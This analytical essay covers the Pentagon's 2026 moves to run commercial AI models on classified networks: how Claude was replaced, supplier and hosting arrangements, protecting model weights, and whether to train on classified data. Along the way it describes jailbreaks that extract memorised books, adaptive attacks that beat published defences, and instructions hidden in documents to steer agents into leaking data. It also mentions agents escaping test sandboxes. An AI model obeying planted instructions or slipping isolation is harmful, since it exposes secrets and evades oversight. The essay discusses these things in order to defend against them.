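On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the others. The War Department release says the Pentagon may put the products to "lawful operational use", which is close to the clause Anthropic had refused. It also says the companies will provide "resources" to run their products at both levels, but doesn't specify whether these are processors, staff or money.

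The eight companies supply different things. Emil Michael said on television that day that the Pentagon had wanted several kinds of supplier, Breaking Defense reported. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which makes Grok, sell access to models whose weights they keep private. Nvidia, best known for its processors, also publishes models that anyone may download, and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, has said it will do the same. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mostly rent out machines that run other companies' models.

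The release names no models or versions. It also leaves out prices, delivery dates, who will run the models, who will see the prompts and which safety filters will apply. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing the details. An agreement to deploy a model is separate from the authorization to operate it, which an official has to sign for a particular system.

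The release supports its claims about speed with figures from GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million people had used in five months. That portal is unclassified, so the figures are weak evidence of how the same tools would perform on SIPRNet. According to Federal News Network, Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said the department wanted GenAI.mil to offer several models at IL5, IL6 and IL7, and expected more within a few months. ChatGPT and Grok were added to the portal on August 31, and DefenseScoop reported that they were cleared only at IL5.

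### Taking Claude out

The replacement of Claude is the best-documented case of an agency changing models on sealed networks. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reported that Trump announced a six-month phase-out on February 27. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the Pentagon had to replace the model while using it in a war. On March 5 the Pentagon said it had told Anthropic that the designation was "effective immediately", according to Fortune (2026). The 180-day order to remove the company's products was issued the same day.

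| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Position |
|---|---|---|
| March 17 | 12 | Moving off Claude will take more than a month to begin |
| May 1 | 57 | Agreements with eight other companies, some of them unfinished |
| June 8 | 95 | Replacement models still under test |
| September 1 | 180 | Deadline |
| September 10 | 189 | "About 90%" moved |
| October 5 | 214 | Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

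The March entry comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The June entry comes from *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) in Tech Times, a minor outlet. That article names OpenAI, Google and xAI as the suppliers of the models under test. Michael gave the September figure to reporters.

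He did not say what the 90 per cent measured. It could be users, systems or the amount of computing, and these could differ widely if a few large systems did most of the computing. If the figure and the October date are both right, the last tenth took 25 days. That is close to the average pace up to then, so these numbers show no sign of a long tail of systems that nobody could convert.

Michael had said that Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs, moved to other models "months ago", but the BBC's sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and still in use a week before October 5, including in operations against Iran (carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Both accounts could be right if the main parts of Maven had switched and some users or functions had not. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors,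 several of them anonymous, and Michael had a reason to present the change as a success.

It is also a little uncertain whether the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's models entirely. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Asked on CNBC on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered more narrowly: "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". His wording leaves room for other uses, though Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposted his remarks, is a weak source. Neither statement mentions the NSA, a Pentagon agency that had been using Mythos.

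The 214 days include more than the technical work of changing a model. The period began with a political order, and for about the first three months the Pentagon was still arranging and testing replacements. Users were also reluctant to switch. A former senior defence official told the BBC that there was concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools, and Federal News Network had reported in May that military users were slow to give Claude up. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at CSET, told the BBC that the delay was a sign that such models "are not just plug and play".

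Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins its appeal. A small supplier that built its software around Claude may have to do the same conversion work as the Pentagon without the Pentagon's staff or budget.

### What a spare model costs

Michael said that, even without the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". According to Vincent, he reasoned that any single supplier may fall behind its rivals and leave users with a worse tool. The dispute was another reason not to rely on one model, because the Pentagon had no replacement ready for Claude.

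The main drawback of using several suppliers' models is repeated work. If three suppliers each release a model every three months, an agency has to do 24 installations a year across SIPRNet and JWICS, compared with eight for one supplier. Some of the work carries over from one version to the next, but little carries over between suppliers. ChatGPT needed months of its own security testing before it joined GenAI.mil, according to Defense One's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, although Gemini had been running there since December.

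The offices that use the models also repeat work. Suppose a command has 40 tools, each with standing instructions worded to suit one model. To know that every tool works with each of three models, the command has to run 120 sets of checks instead of 40, and repeat 40 of them whenever one supplier sends a new version. The Pentagon says it is building an "architecture" that prevents dependence on one vendor. A common interface that lets any tool send a prompt to any model would be a sensible part of that. Programmers would not have to rewrite the connections, but a model might still misread instructions written for another.

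A cheaper policy is to keep one main model and one approved spare. The spare needs few processors because its weights can be stored on disc and loaded onto the main model's machines when needed. But testing the spare requires extra processors, and staff must keep retesting the agency's tools with it, or many may fail when the agency switches models.

The saving depends on how often a supplier becomes unusable. Let *q* be the chance that this happens to any one supplier in a year, and *c* the chance of an event that stops all of them at once. If an agency has *k* suppliers that otherwise fail independently, the chance of having no usable model at some point is roughly

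*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ᵏ.

With invented values of 10 per cent for *q* and 3 per cent for *c*, one supplier gives a risk of 12.7 per cent, two give 4.0 per cent and three give 3.1 per cent. The second supplier removes most of the risk, but the third removes very little because most of the remaining risk comes from the common cause. On classified networks that might be a fault in the cloud region that hosts all the models, or a shortage of processors. Some of the eight companies depend on others. Nvidia makes processors that most of the others use and has a stake in Reflection, and Microsoft and Amazon provide the classified clouds where other companies' models run.

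A third supplier may still be worth having for the quality of its model or for the bargaining power it gives the agency. An agency with an approved alternative can refuse a suspicious new version from one supplier and still get a newer model from another.

### OpenAI's staff inside a classified cloud

One way to run a supplier's model is with the supplier's help. OpenAI agreed to such an arrangement with the Pentagon on February 27, the same day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that runs only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a vehicle. OpenAI runs and updates its safety filters and keeps "full discretion" over them. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

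OpenAI's three red lines are mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The agreement lets the Pentagon use the model for all lawful purposes, so OpenAI relies on its filters and staff to notice a breach. It can terminate the contract if it finds one.

Suppose an analyst asks the model to trace several hundred Americans through location data that the government bought from a broker. A filter flags the prompt, and a cleared OpenAI researcher reads it inside the classified cloud. On Claude Gov, the same prompt would raise a risk score that nobody at Anthropic could see. But the OpenAI researcher cannot describe a classified prompt to colleagues without clearances, who may include the people who would decide whether to end the contract. OpenAI does not explain how it would handle that, or whether its filters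 can block a prompt or only report it.

OpenAI therefore has more control over a running model than Anthropic had. Staff inside the cloud who control the filters might be able to interrupt work during an operation, as the government wrongly claimed Anthropic could. The Pentagon evidently accepted this access because it trusted OpenAI more or preferred its terms.

The published contract language is weaker than the red lines in places. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". OpenAI answers that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. This argument is reasonable for a weapon that must work with its radio jammed, but poor for a drone that could use a cloud model through its link to a data centre.

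OpenAI added wording on March 2 that prohibits "deliberate" surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers, and said that the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies would need a new agreement. The word "deliberate" leaves open the case that worried Amodei, in which a model collects more about Americans than its user intended. OpenAI says the contract locks in current laws and policies, so later changes cannot loosen its limits. But the extract it published specifies a dated version only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

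Outsiders cannot settle these questions because neither side has released the full contract, which The Intercept (2026) called "the only proof that matters". The outlet later sued for contract records and received a document in which the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the document a draft and said it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft.

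The clause appears in a modification of OpenAI's 2025 contract. According to a signed form, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with the same number on February 6, three weeks before the classified agreement. Even if the clause was final, it would not show that OpenAI trained a more compliant model for classified networks, though the Pentagon wanted one, at least in a draft.

### A fixed copy in a contractor's hands

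Claude Gov ran as a fixed copy on machines that a cloud company or contractor operated, and Microsoft's Top Secret copy of GPT-4 was similar. In this arrangement the operator holds the weights. Its cleared administrators can log in and can probably see prompts if their work requires it. The supplier does not see the prompts or logs, and can change the weights only by sending a new model. The supplier also cannot switch the copy off, so the Pentagon could keep using Claude for seven months after Anthropic had publicly refused its terms.

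Under this arrangement, an agency depends less on the model's supplier and more on the company that operates the platform. Maven's users kept the same platform when the model behind it changed. If the Pentagon broke with Palantir instead, it would also have to replace the screens, data connections and access rules. That could also affect allies, some of whom use Maven to share intelligence with the United States, according to the BBC.

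### A sealed appliance in the customer's building

A government that does not want to depend on a foreign company's data centre can buy the whole installation and put it in its own building. Google sells a version of its cloud for this, a set of racks that needs no connection to Google or the internet. It also sells the smaller appliance that the Pentagon has approved at IL6.

European governments have bought the larger version. BWI, which runs the German armed forces' computing, announced in 2025 that it would install two physically separate copies by the end of 2027. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud in September 2025, and NATO's communications agency bought the air-gapped cloud that November for the alliance's analysis and training centre in Poland. These contracts cover computing in general, so they are not evidence that a language model is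 already processing allied secrets. But Google offers Gemini on the same racks, so an ally could add it without building a new site.

*Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists OpenAI's cyber-defence partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and European Union institutions. These partnerships provide "trusted access" to OpenAI's models, but the company does not describe any copy of them on an ally's classified network.

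The customer controls access to the building and logins, but may hire the supplier or a vetted local company to operate the machines. Prompts stay with the operator. The supplier ships updates, and the customer decides when to install them. If the supplier or its government cuts the customer off, the appliance keeps running the last installed version unless its licence expires.

The supplier has to place its most valuable files, the model weights, in a building it does not control. One answer is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor.

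1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor.

2. When the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software that is about to run and signs it with that key.

3. A separate service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

4. The processor decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the operating system and the customer's administrators cannot read.

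On the internet, the supplier could run the service in step 3 and refuse the key to an altered machine. Behind an air gap, that service also has to be inside the building, so the supplier can no longer decide to withhold the key after delivery. The protection is also weakest against someone who can open the machine. In 2025 researchers described an attack, TEE.fail, that recovered secret keys from current processors using a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. An ally's defence ministry is unlikely to do this, but a thief with a few undisturbed hours in the server room might.

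### Open weights on the government's own machines

Michael described open-source AI as "a new effort" for the Pentagon. Nvidia's open models are the clearest example among the eight suppliers. A government can download an open model on an unclassified network, check its fingerprint against the one the publisher signed, transfer it to the classified network, and run it on machines that only its own staff operate. The May release does not specify which models Nvidia or Reflection will provide, or whether the Pentagon will run them this way.

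A supplier cannot see the prompts or withdraw weights that a government already has, at least if the licence has no end date. If the model refuses legitimate work, engineers on the classified side can retrain it themselves instead of waiting for a company to send another one. But the government has to find those engineers, and the model has only the filters they install. Los Alamos is an intermediate case, because the laboratory holds OpenAI's weights on its own machine but under a licence.

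Publishing a model also helps attackers. A foreign intelligence service that suspects the Pentagon of using a particular open model can download the same model. It could then try 100,000 wordings of a hidden instruction on its own computers and plant the most effective one in a document it expects American analysts to collect. With a private model, it would have to test the wordings on a commercial service, where the supplier might notice, or on a different model. A government can make this harder by retraining its copy and keeping secret which model it uses.

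Publishing a model openly also lets many outsiders look for faults, and some publishers release part of their training data. Neither makes it much easier to find a well-hidden trigger in the weights.

### What a thief could take

Model weights are worth stealing because they are easy to copy and contain the results of expensive training. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation study, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways to attack weights. They defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop, from amateurs at level one to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level five. They thought companies could not reach level five without help from national security agencies.

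A classified network meets some of the recommendations for protecting model weights, such as vetted staff, guarded buildings and no route in from the internet. It conflicts with the recommendation to keep the weights in as few places as possible, because every network needs its own copy. A model on SIPRNet, on JWICS and on the supplier's own machines has at least three copies, and a thief needs only the least protected one. For an ordinary commercial model, that is more likely to be the supplier's copy, so strict protection on SIPRNet does little for the weights, though it still protects the prompts.

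Claude Gov was a more tempting target because it refused fewer requests about military operations and threats. The copy at Anthropic, which trained the model, mattered as much as the Pentagon's.

Limiting outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights over a network. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and each receives 100 kilobytes of text a day, about as much as a long report. The service then sends out one gigabyte a day. If the operators cap traffic at that amount, a thief who replaced every answer with stolen weights would need 1,000 days to remove a one-terabyte model. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced controls of this sort on its own systems. These controls don't stop an administrator from walking out with a drive. Requiring two people to approve any access to the weights is more useful against that kind of theft.

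Equipment in the field needs other protection because an enemy can capture it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon classified AI push expected to drive demand for rugged embedded computing* predicts demand for chips that start only approved software and for casings that resist tampering. These are possible requirements, as the Pentagon has not published its own. OpenAI refuses to put models on such devices, which avoids the risk of capture as well as the risk of their use in autonomous weapons.

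Somebody has to test the isolation, no matter who runs the model. In 2026, AI agents got out of several test environments that their developers had believed were isolated. The table compares the four arrangements assuming that the isolation holds.

| | Supplier helps run the service in a classified cloud | Contractor or cloud company runs a fixed copy | Sealed appliance in the customer's building | Government runs open weights |
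|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's February 2026 agreement | Claude Gov; GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | Google's air-gapped cloud in Germany | A published Nvidia model |
| Who holds the weights | Supplier and cloud company | Cloud company or contractor | Customer, possibly in encrypted form | Government, and anyone who downloads them |
| Who can log in | Cleared users, cloud staff and supplier's staff | Cleared users and operator's staff | Customer's staff, or a company it hires | Government staff |
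| Who sees prompts | Government, and probably supplier's cleared staff | Government and perhaps the operator | Customer, or a company it hires | Government |
| Who can patch it | Supplier updates filters; new weights need approval | Operator changes instructions and filters; supplier sends new weights | Supplier ships updates; customer installs them | Government |
| Who can withdraw it | Government; supplier by ending the contract | Government or operator | Customer; supplier can only stop updates | Government |
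| What a thief or insider could take | Weights, prompts and details of the filters | Weights, prompts and logs | Prompts, and weights if the encryption fails | Prompts, documents and any private retraining |

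## 2026: training on classified data and serving several levels

A fixed copy of a model contains only what its supplier trained into it, and retrieval adds secret documents to the prompt without changing the weights. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The weights would then contain some secrets, and the Pentagon would have to decide who may use such a model and on which network.

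### The March plan

According to beSpacific's extract from *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a US defence official expected this training to make models more accurate and effective in certain tasks. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* suggests that a trained model could handle situations that resemble past ones the public never heard about. Retrieval can find the old report if the search goes well, but it doesn't change the model's skills. A model trained on twenty years of battlefield assessments might learn how they tend to go wrong, which may not be written down in any of them.

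Training would take place in a data centre accredited for classified projects, where a copy of the model would be combined with the data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The Decoder reports that earlier training contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

These safeguards mostly protect against outsiders. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole Pentagon used one such model, staff could get answers based on information they had no clearance to see.

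It is unclear whether any company has started training models on classified data. On June 5 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave officials 90 days to write a computing plan. According to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*, the plan should include high-security AI computing facilities and a test range, if Congress funds them. Such facilities could be used to train models on classified data, though they would also ease the shortage of processors for running ordinary copies of models.

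The models on GenAI.mil offer little evidence either way. Vincent described them in September as "government-tuned" but did not say what data the companies had used. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), OpenAI said that data processed on the portal stays in the government's environment and does not train its public or commercial models. That promise would still allow a separate government model to be trained on the data, and the portal is unclassified.

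### One report raises the whole model

Under the label rules that grew out of Bell and LaPadula's work, a document that draws on two sources gets the lowest label that dominates both. A trained model draws on everything in its training set, so the cautious course is to label it in the same way. If the training documents have labels (L₁, C₁) to (Lₙ, Cₙ), the model's label is

(the highest of L₁ … Lₙ, C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ).

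Suppose an office of 1,000 people uses two levels, Secret and Top Secret, and two compartments, ORCHID and HERON. Of these people, 600 have a Secret clearance and no compartments, 200 have Secret with ORCHID, 150 have Top Secret with no compartments, 40 have Top Secret with ORCHID, and 10 have Top Secret with both. The office wants to train a model on its files.

| Training data | Label of the model | People who may use it |
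|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Secret reports | Secret | 1,000 |
| The same reports and one Secret ORCHID file | Secret, ORCHID | 250 |
| The same reports and one Top Secret report | Top Secret | 200 |
| The same reports, one Secret ORCHID file and one Top Secret HERON report | Top Secret, ORCHID, HERON | 10 |

In the last row, 990 people cannot use the model because of two files out of 50,002. Everything the model writes also gets the same label. A reviewer can read an answer and lower its label if it is harmless, but nobody can do this for the model itself, because nobody can inspect its weights to see what information they contain.

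The trained weights could not go back to the supplier's ordinary offices either. Each time the supplier released a better model, engineers would have to bring it in and repeat the training on the classified side, using processors that were already scarce in 2026. Doing that within Hegseth's 30-day target would be very hard.

Trump's memorandum also directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models and share the results with each other, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The label rule limits this sharing, because the more restricted files an agency trains on, the fewer other agencies can use the model.

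### How much a model remembers

The rule assumes that a model might reproduce any document it was trained on. Whether it does depends on memorisation, meaning that the model has stored a passage well enough to reproduce it. Memorising a text is one way for a model to get better at predicting it in training.

Someone can extract a memorised passage from a model by giving it the passage's opening words and asking for the rest. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues used this method in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) and estimated that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training text. Memorisation increased with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the training data and the number of opening words given.

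Newer and larger models can reproduce far longer texts. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked commercial chatbots to continue the openings of well-known books. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced up to 95.8 per cent of a book. GPT-4.1 produced only 4 per cent before it refused to continue.

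Harry Potter is a poor stand-in for a Secret report because the web is full of copies of the books and quotations from them. A model is much less likely to reproduce a report word for word if it appears only once in the training data. But military documents often repeat the same information. A source's name or a missile's range may appear in drafts, daily summaries and briefings, and a user could learn it from the model without ever seeing the original wording.

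A large model probably has enough room in its weights to memorize a large collection of reports. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with one trillion parameters could store 450 gigabytes, while a million ten-page reports contain about 20 gigabytes of text. The comparison is rough because the estimate comes from much smaller models and a real model uses most of its capacity for public text.

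Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on memorisation by adding random noise during training, which restricts how much any one passage can affect the finished model. For a privacy setting ε, including a passage can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. Google used this method in 2025 to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. It set ε to 2, which limits the change to a factor of about 7.4, for passages of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Google said that models trained this way were about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

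Differential privacy protects a single passage better than a fact repeated across many. If a source's name appears in 20 passages, the limit on their combined effect is a factor of e⁴⁰, which is too large to protect the name. Officials who gave a model trained this way a lower label would also have to accept a small leak, just as the Orange Book allowed slow covert channels. Published accounts of the March plan don't indicate that the Pentagon intends to use this method.

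### Secrets that no document contains

Even the label rule can be too lenient. It gives a combination of documents the lowest label that dominates all of them, but US rules let officials classify a compilation of facts at a higher level than any of the facts alone. Suppose three unclassified documents show that a port's cranes will be under repair until May 3, that 400 hotel rooms near the port are booked from May 4, and that a fuel order doubles that week. Anyone who reads all three can guess when a unit will move, but the label rule would mark the combination Unclassified.

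Officials cannot check every combination of documents in advance, since even a hundred documents can form 161,700 sets of three. Classification worked tolerably well without such checks partly because few people had time to read everything.

Garrett Lee of Broadcom posed a hypothetical question about unit readiness that raises the same difficulty. He concluded that organisations have to protect what an AI system can infer as well as the documents it receives. According to MeriTalk, he said those inferences include "insights we don't even know our data could reveal".

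A model can also combine facts during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones, without giving the city's name in any training document. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and on more complicated problems. Still, the results show that removing every document that states a secret does not always keep a model from learning it.

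### Four ways to serve people with different clearances

According to Edwards, Cameron Stanley said in mid-2026 that the Pentagon was considering taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. An agency can serve people with different clearances in at least four ways.

One option is to train a separate copy of the model for each label. The Secret copy learns only from Secret and unclassified documents, while the Top Secret copy may learn from those as well as Top Secret ones, since reading down is allowed. No question can get a Top Secret fact out of the Secret copy if the fact was never in its training data. This is as close to a guarantee as a language model allows, but it is expensive. The office in the example has only 1,000 people but needs five copies to give each group a model trained on everything that group may see.

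A cheaper design uses one shared base model and a small add-on for each label. In a common method, the base keeps its table of weights W, and the add-on supplies two narrow tables A and B, so the system uses

W + AB.

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If A and B are 16 numbers wide, they contain about 262,000 in total, or 1/256 as many. Engineers train only A and B on the classified documents and leave W unchanged. The platform loads an add-on only if the user's label dominates the add-on's label.

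Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Permissioned LLMs*, using public datasets in place of separate departments' files. For people entitled to several departments' files, they tried merging the separate add-ons and training new ones on the combined data. They measured the separation partly with attacks that try to tell which data a model was trained on.

If the base contains no secrets and the platform always loads the right add-on, a user cannot access what another group's add-on learned. That is also a guarantee, but it relies on ordinary software to choose the add-on and to keep users apart while they share processors. SIPRNet and JWICS are separate networks, so each needs its own base model, which limits the savings. Add-ons make more sense for the compartments within one network.

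The third way is to train the model on no secrets and use retrieval, with a filter that checks each user's clearance. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for such systems. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If her assistant had been trained on the whole agency's files, she could ask it for the real names of those sources. With retrieval, the assistant searches a library that contains only documents for her work. It can't reveal the China reports because they are in neither the library nor the model.

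The system has to filter out passages the analyst may not see before it searches. If it searched everything, removed those passages, and then told her it had hidden three results about a certain Chinese shipyard, she would learn that the agency had reports on it. Old systems that denied requests to see a ship's secret cargo had the same problem.

Many of these systems also delete questions and answers at the end of a session, German reports. This removes one way for one user's secrets to reach another, but it can also destroy the evidence engineers need to trace a bad answer. Several of the people German interviewed sell the systems they described. Ask Sage, one such product, had 14,000 subscribing teams at 27 US government agencies, which is evidence of demand but doesn't show that the product is secure.

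Retrieval can guarantee that a forbidden passage does not reach the prompt, but it can't stop a model from working out a secret from passages the user is allowed to see. It also doesn't give the model the skills that the March plan was meant to provide. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." She added that a model can't do its job if an agency gives it too little information.

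The remaining option is to train one model on everything and also train it to refuse questions that exceed the user's clearance. Liu and colleagues proposed a version of this in *SudoLM* (2024), where the model uses restricted knowledge only if the prompt contains a secret key. This would be the cheapest design to run, but the model would only tend to withhold secrets, because they are still in its weights and the only barrier is behaviour it learned from examples.

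Trained behaviour can be bypassed, as the extraction of books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hostile instructions in documents. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, though the original evaluations of most defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Even a model that answered only one forbidden question in 1,000 would probably leak something to a user who kept asking.

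The Pentagon has also wanted models that refuse less, judging by the disputed OpenAI contract clause that Biddle reported. Refusing to help plan an attack is different from refusing to reveal compartmented information, but training against refusals in general could easily weaken both.

| Design | What keeps a Top Secret fact from a Secret user | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy for each label | The user's copy never learned the fact | Guarantee, if the labels on the training data are right | Cost, which grows with every compartment |
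| Shared base with an add-on for each label | The platform does not load the add-on that learned it | Guarantee, if the platform also works correctly | Little saving between networks; combining add-ons is difficult |
| Retrieval filtered by clearance | The passage never enters the prompt | Guarantee for passages, if the labels and filter are right | The model learns no new skills and can still infer secrets |
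| Refusal learned in training | The model usually declines to answer | Tendency | The fact is in the weights, and a jailbreak may bring it out |

A reasonable arrangement for now would be for each network to run a model trained on unclassified data, with filtered retrieval and an add-on for the few tasks where retrieval has clearly failed. Refusal training is still useful as an extra barrier, but it shouldn't determine a model's classification label.

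### Agents with tools on two networks

Because an agent can read files and write to other programs, it can move information from one place to another without anyone pasting it.

If Ann used an agent, Ben would not need to write the program that copied her ORCHID file into the fuel report. He could put an instruction to make the copy in a document he expected the agent to read. The agent works with Ann's permissions, so if it follows the instruction, it writes the data down to a lower level.

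The danger is greater if the agent has tools on two networks. Suppose Ann's agent runs on SIPRNet but can also search the internet through a cross-domain solution. The rules permit reading down, but searching the internet also sends a query out of SIPRNet. If the agent searches for the depth of a particular pier, the query reveals to people outside SIPRNet that somebody is interested in that pier. Letting the agent search a copy of public text stored on SIPRNet instead avoids the problem.

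Information-flow control applies the old label rules to agents. Ordinary software outside the model keeps a label for the agent, raises it as needed to cover whatever the agent reads, and checks it before each action. Once the agent has read the ORCHID file, its label is Secret with ORCHID, so the software blocks the agent from changing the fuel report. The block applies whether the instruction came from Ann or Ben, even if the model can't tell which.

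This brings back the problem of labels that drift upwards, since after a morning's reading the agent's label may be so high that it can hardly write anywhere. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called Fides, which can put a file's contents in a sealed variable that the agent can pass to a tool without reading. Ann's agent could then move the ORCHID file from one ORCHID folder to another and still update the fuel report, because it never saw the file's contents.

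Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separate the work between two models in a system called CaMeL.

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.

2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the values that the program needs.

3. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks it against a security policy before any tool uses it.

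A hostile sentence in a document can corrupt a value, such as the depth of a pier, but it cannot add a step to the program. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of a standard set of agent tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with no such defence. Many of those tasks involve things like email and banking, so the loss could be larger or smaller on military work.

The guarantees cover only the routes that the software tracks. An agent could still leak a secret value by opening a public web page once for yes and twice for no, while an observer counts the visits. This is an example of Lampson's confinement problem, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that such side channels remain. Running a separate agent on each network is therefore safer than giving one agent tools on both, even if the software tracks that agent's label perfectly.

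### AI that manages the labels

All of these controls except trained refusal rely on correct labels, and the Pentagon has begun trying to change how it assigns them. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. The Air Force secretary must start a small deployment within 180 days, by April 3, 2027. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the under secretary for intelligence and security will oversee the work, and the chief information officer will help with cybersecurity and expanding the system.

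If the pilot meets its goals, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. These are the first rulings that a piece of information needs protection, and only designated officials may make them. Feinberg's phrase could mean a database where people look up those officials' rulings, or a system that in practice makes the rulings for them. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it would use.

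It is also unclear how complete ACME is. Feinberg's memorandum treats it as a system the Air Force has already developed, but in August the Air Force was still asking companies for ideas for a system to replace manual classification.

The case for automation is strong. The August notice described hundreds of officials working with outdated programs, high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, one person working full-time would need about 2,300 years to read the backlog once. The errors date back to at least 2006, when the Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of New Classification Marking Requirements* cited a GAO audit that found a "widespread lack of consistent and accurate classification markings" in the Pentagon. The document ordered staff to adopt the intelligence agencies' marking rules. AFCEA's *Call To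 Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* (2025) reports that Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, saw many uses for language models in defence, including in security work.

Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling and help allies get information sooner. He thought most information was probably not sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much. But he warned that AI could make mistakes faster, and that an adversary might get wrongly released information from an ally with weaker security. Faster declassification could also make it easier to piece together a secret from releases that are harmless on their own.

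### What a wrong label does

Software acts on a report's label even when the label is wrong, whereas a person who opens the report may notice the error. The consequences of a wrong label depend on which control uses it.

| Control | If the label is too low | If the label is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval filter | People without the right clearance can get the report until someone corrects the label | The model answers without a report that the user was entitled to see |
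| Training set | The secret enters the weights of a model with too low a label | The whole model's label rises, and people lose access to it |
| Cross-domain solution | The device may release the report to a lower network | The device blocks a harmless report |
| Agent's label | The agent may send the contents to a tool on a lower level | The agent loses the right to write to places it needs |

If one in 10,000 reports marked Secret should be Top Secret, an agency that uses 50,000 Secret reports should expect about five to be mislabelled. With retrieval, those five are exposed to people who happen to search for them, and an official can correct the labels and delete the passages from the index. If the agency trains a model on the reports instead, there is an over 99 per cent chance that the training data includes at least one mislabelled report, and correcting its label afterwards does not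 remove it from the weights.

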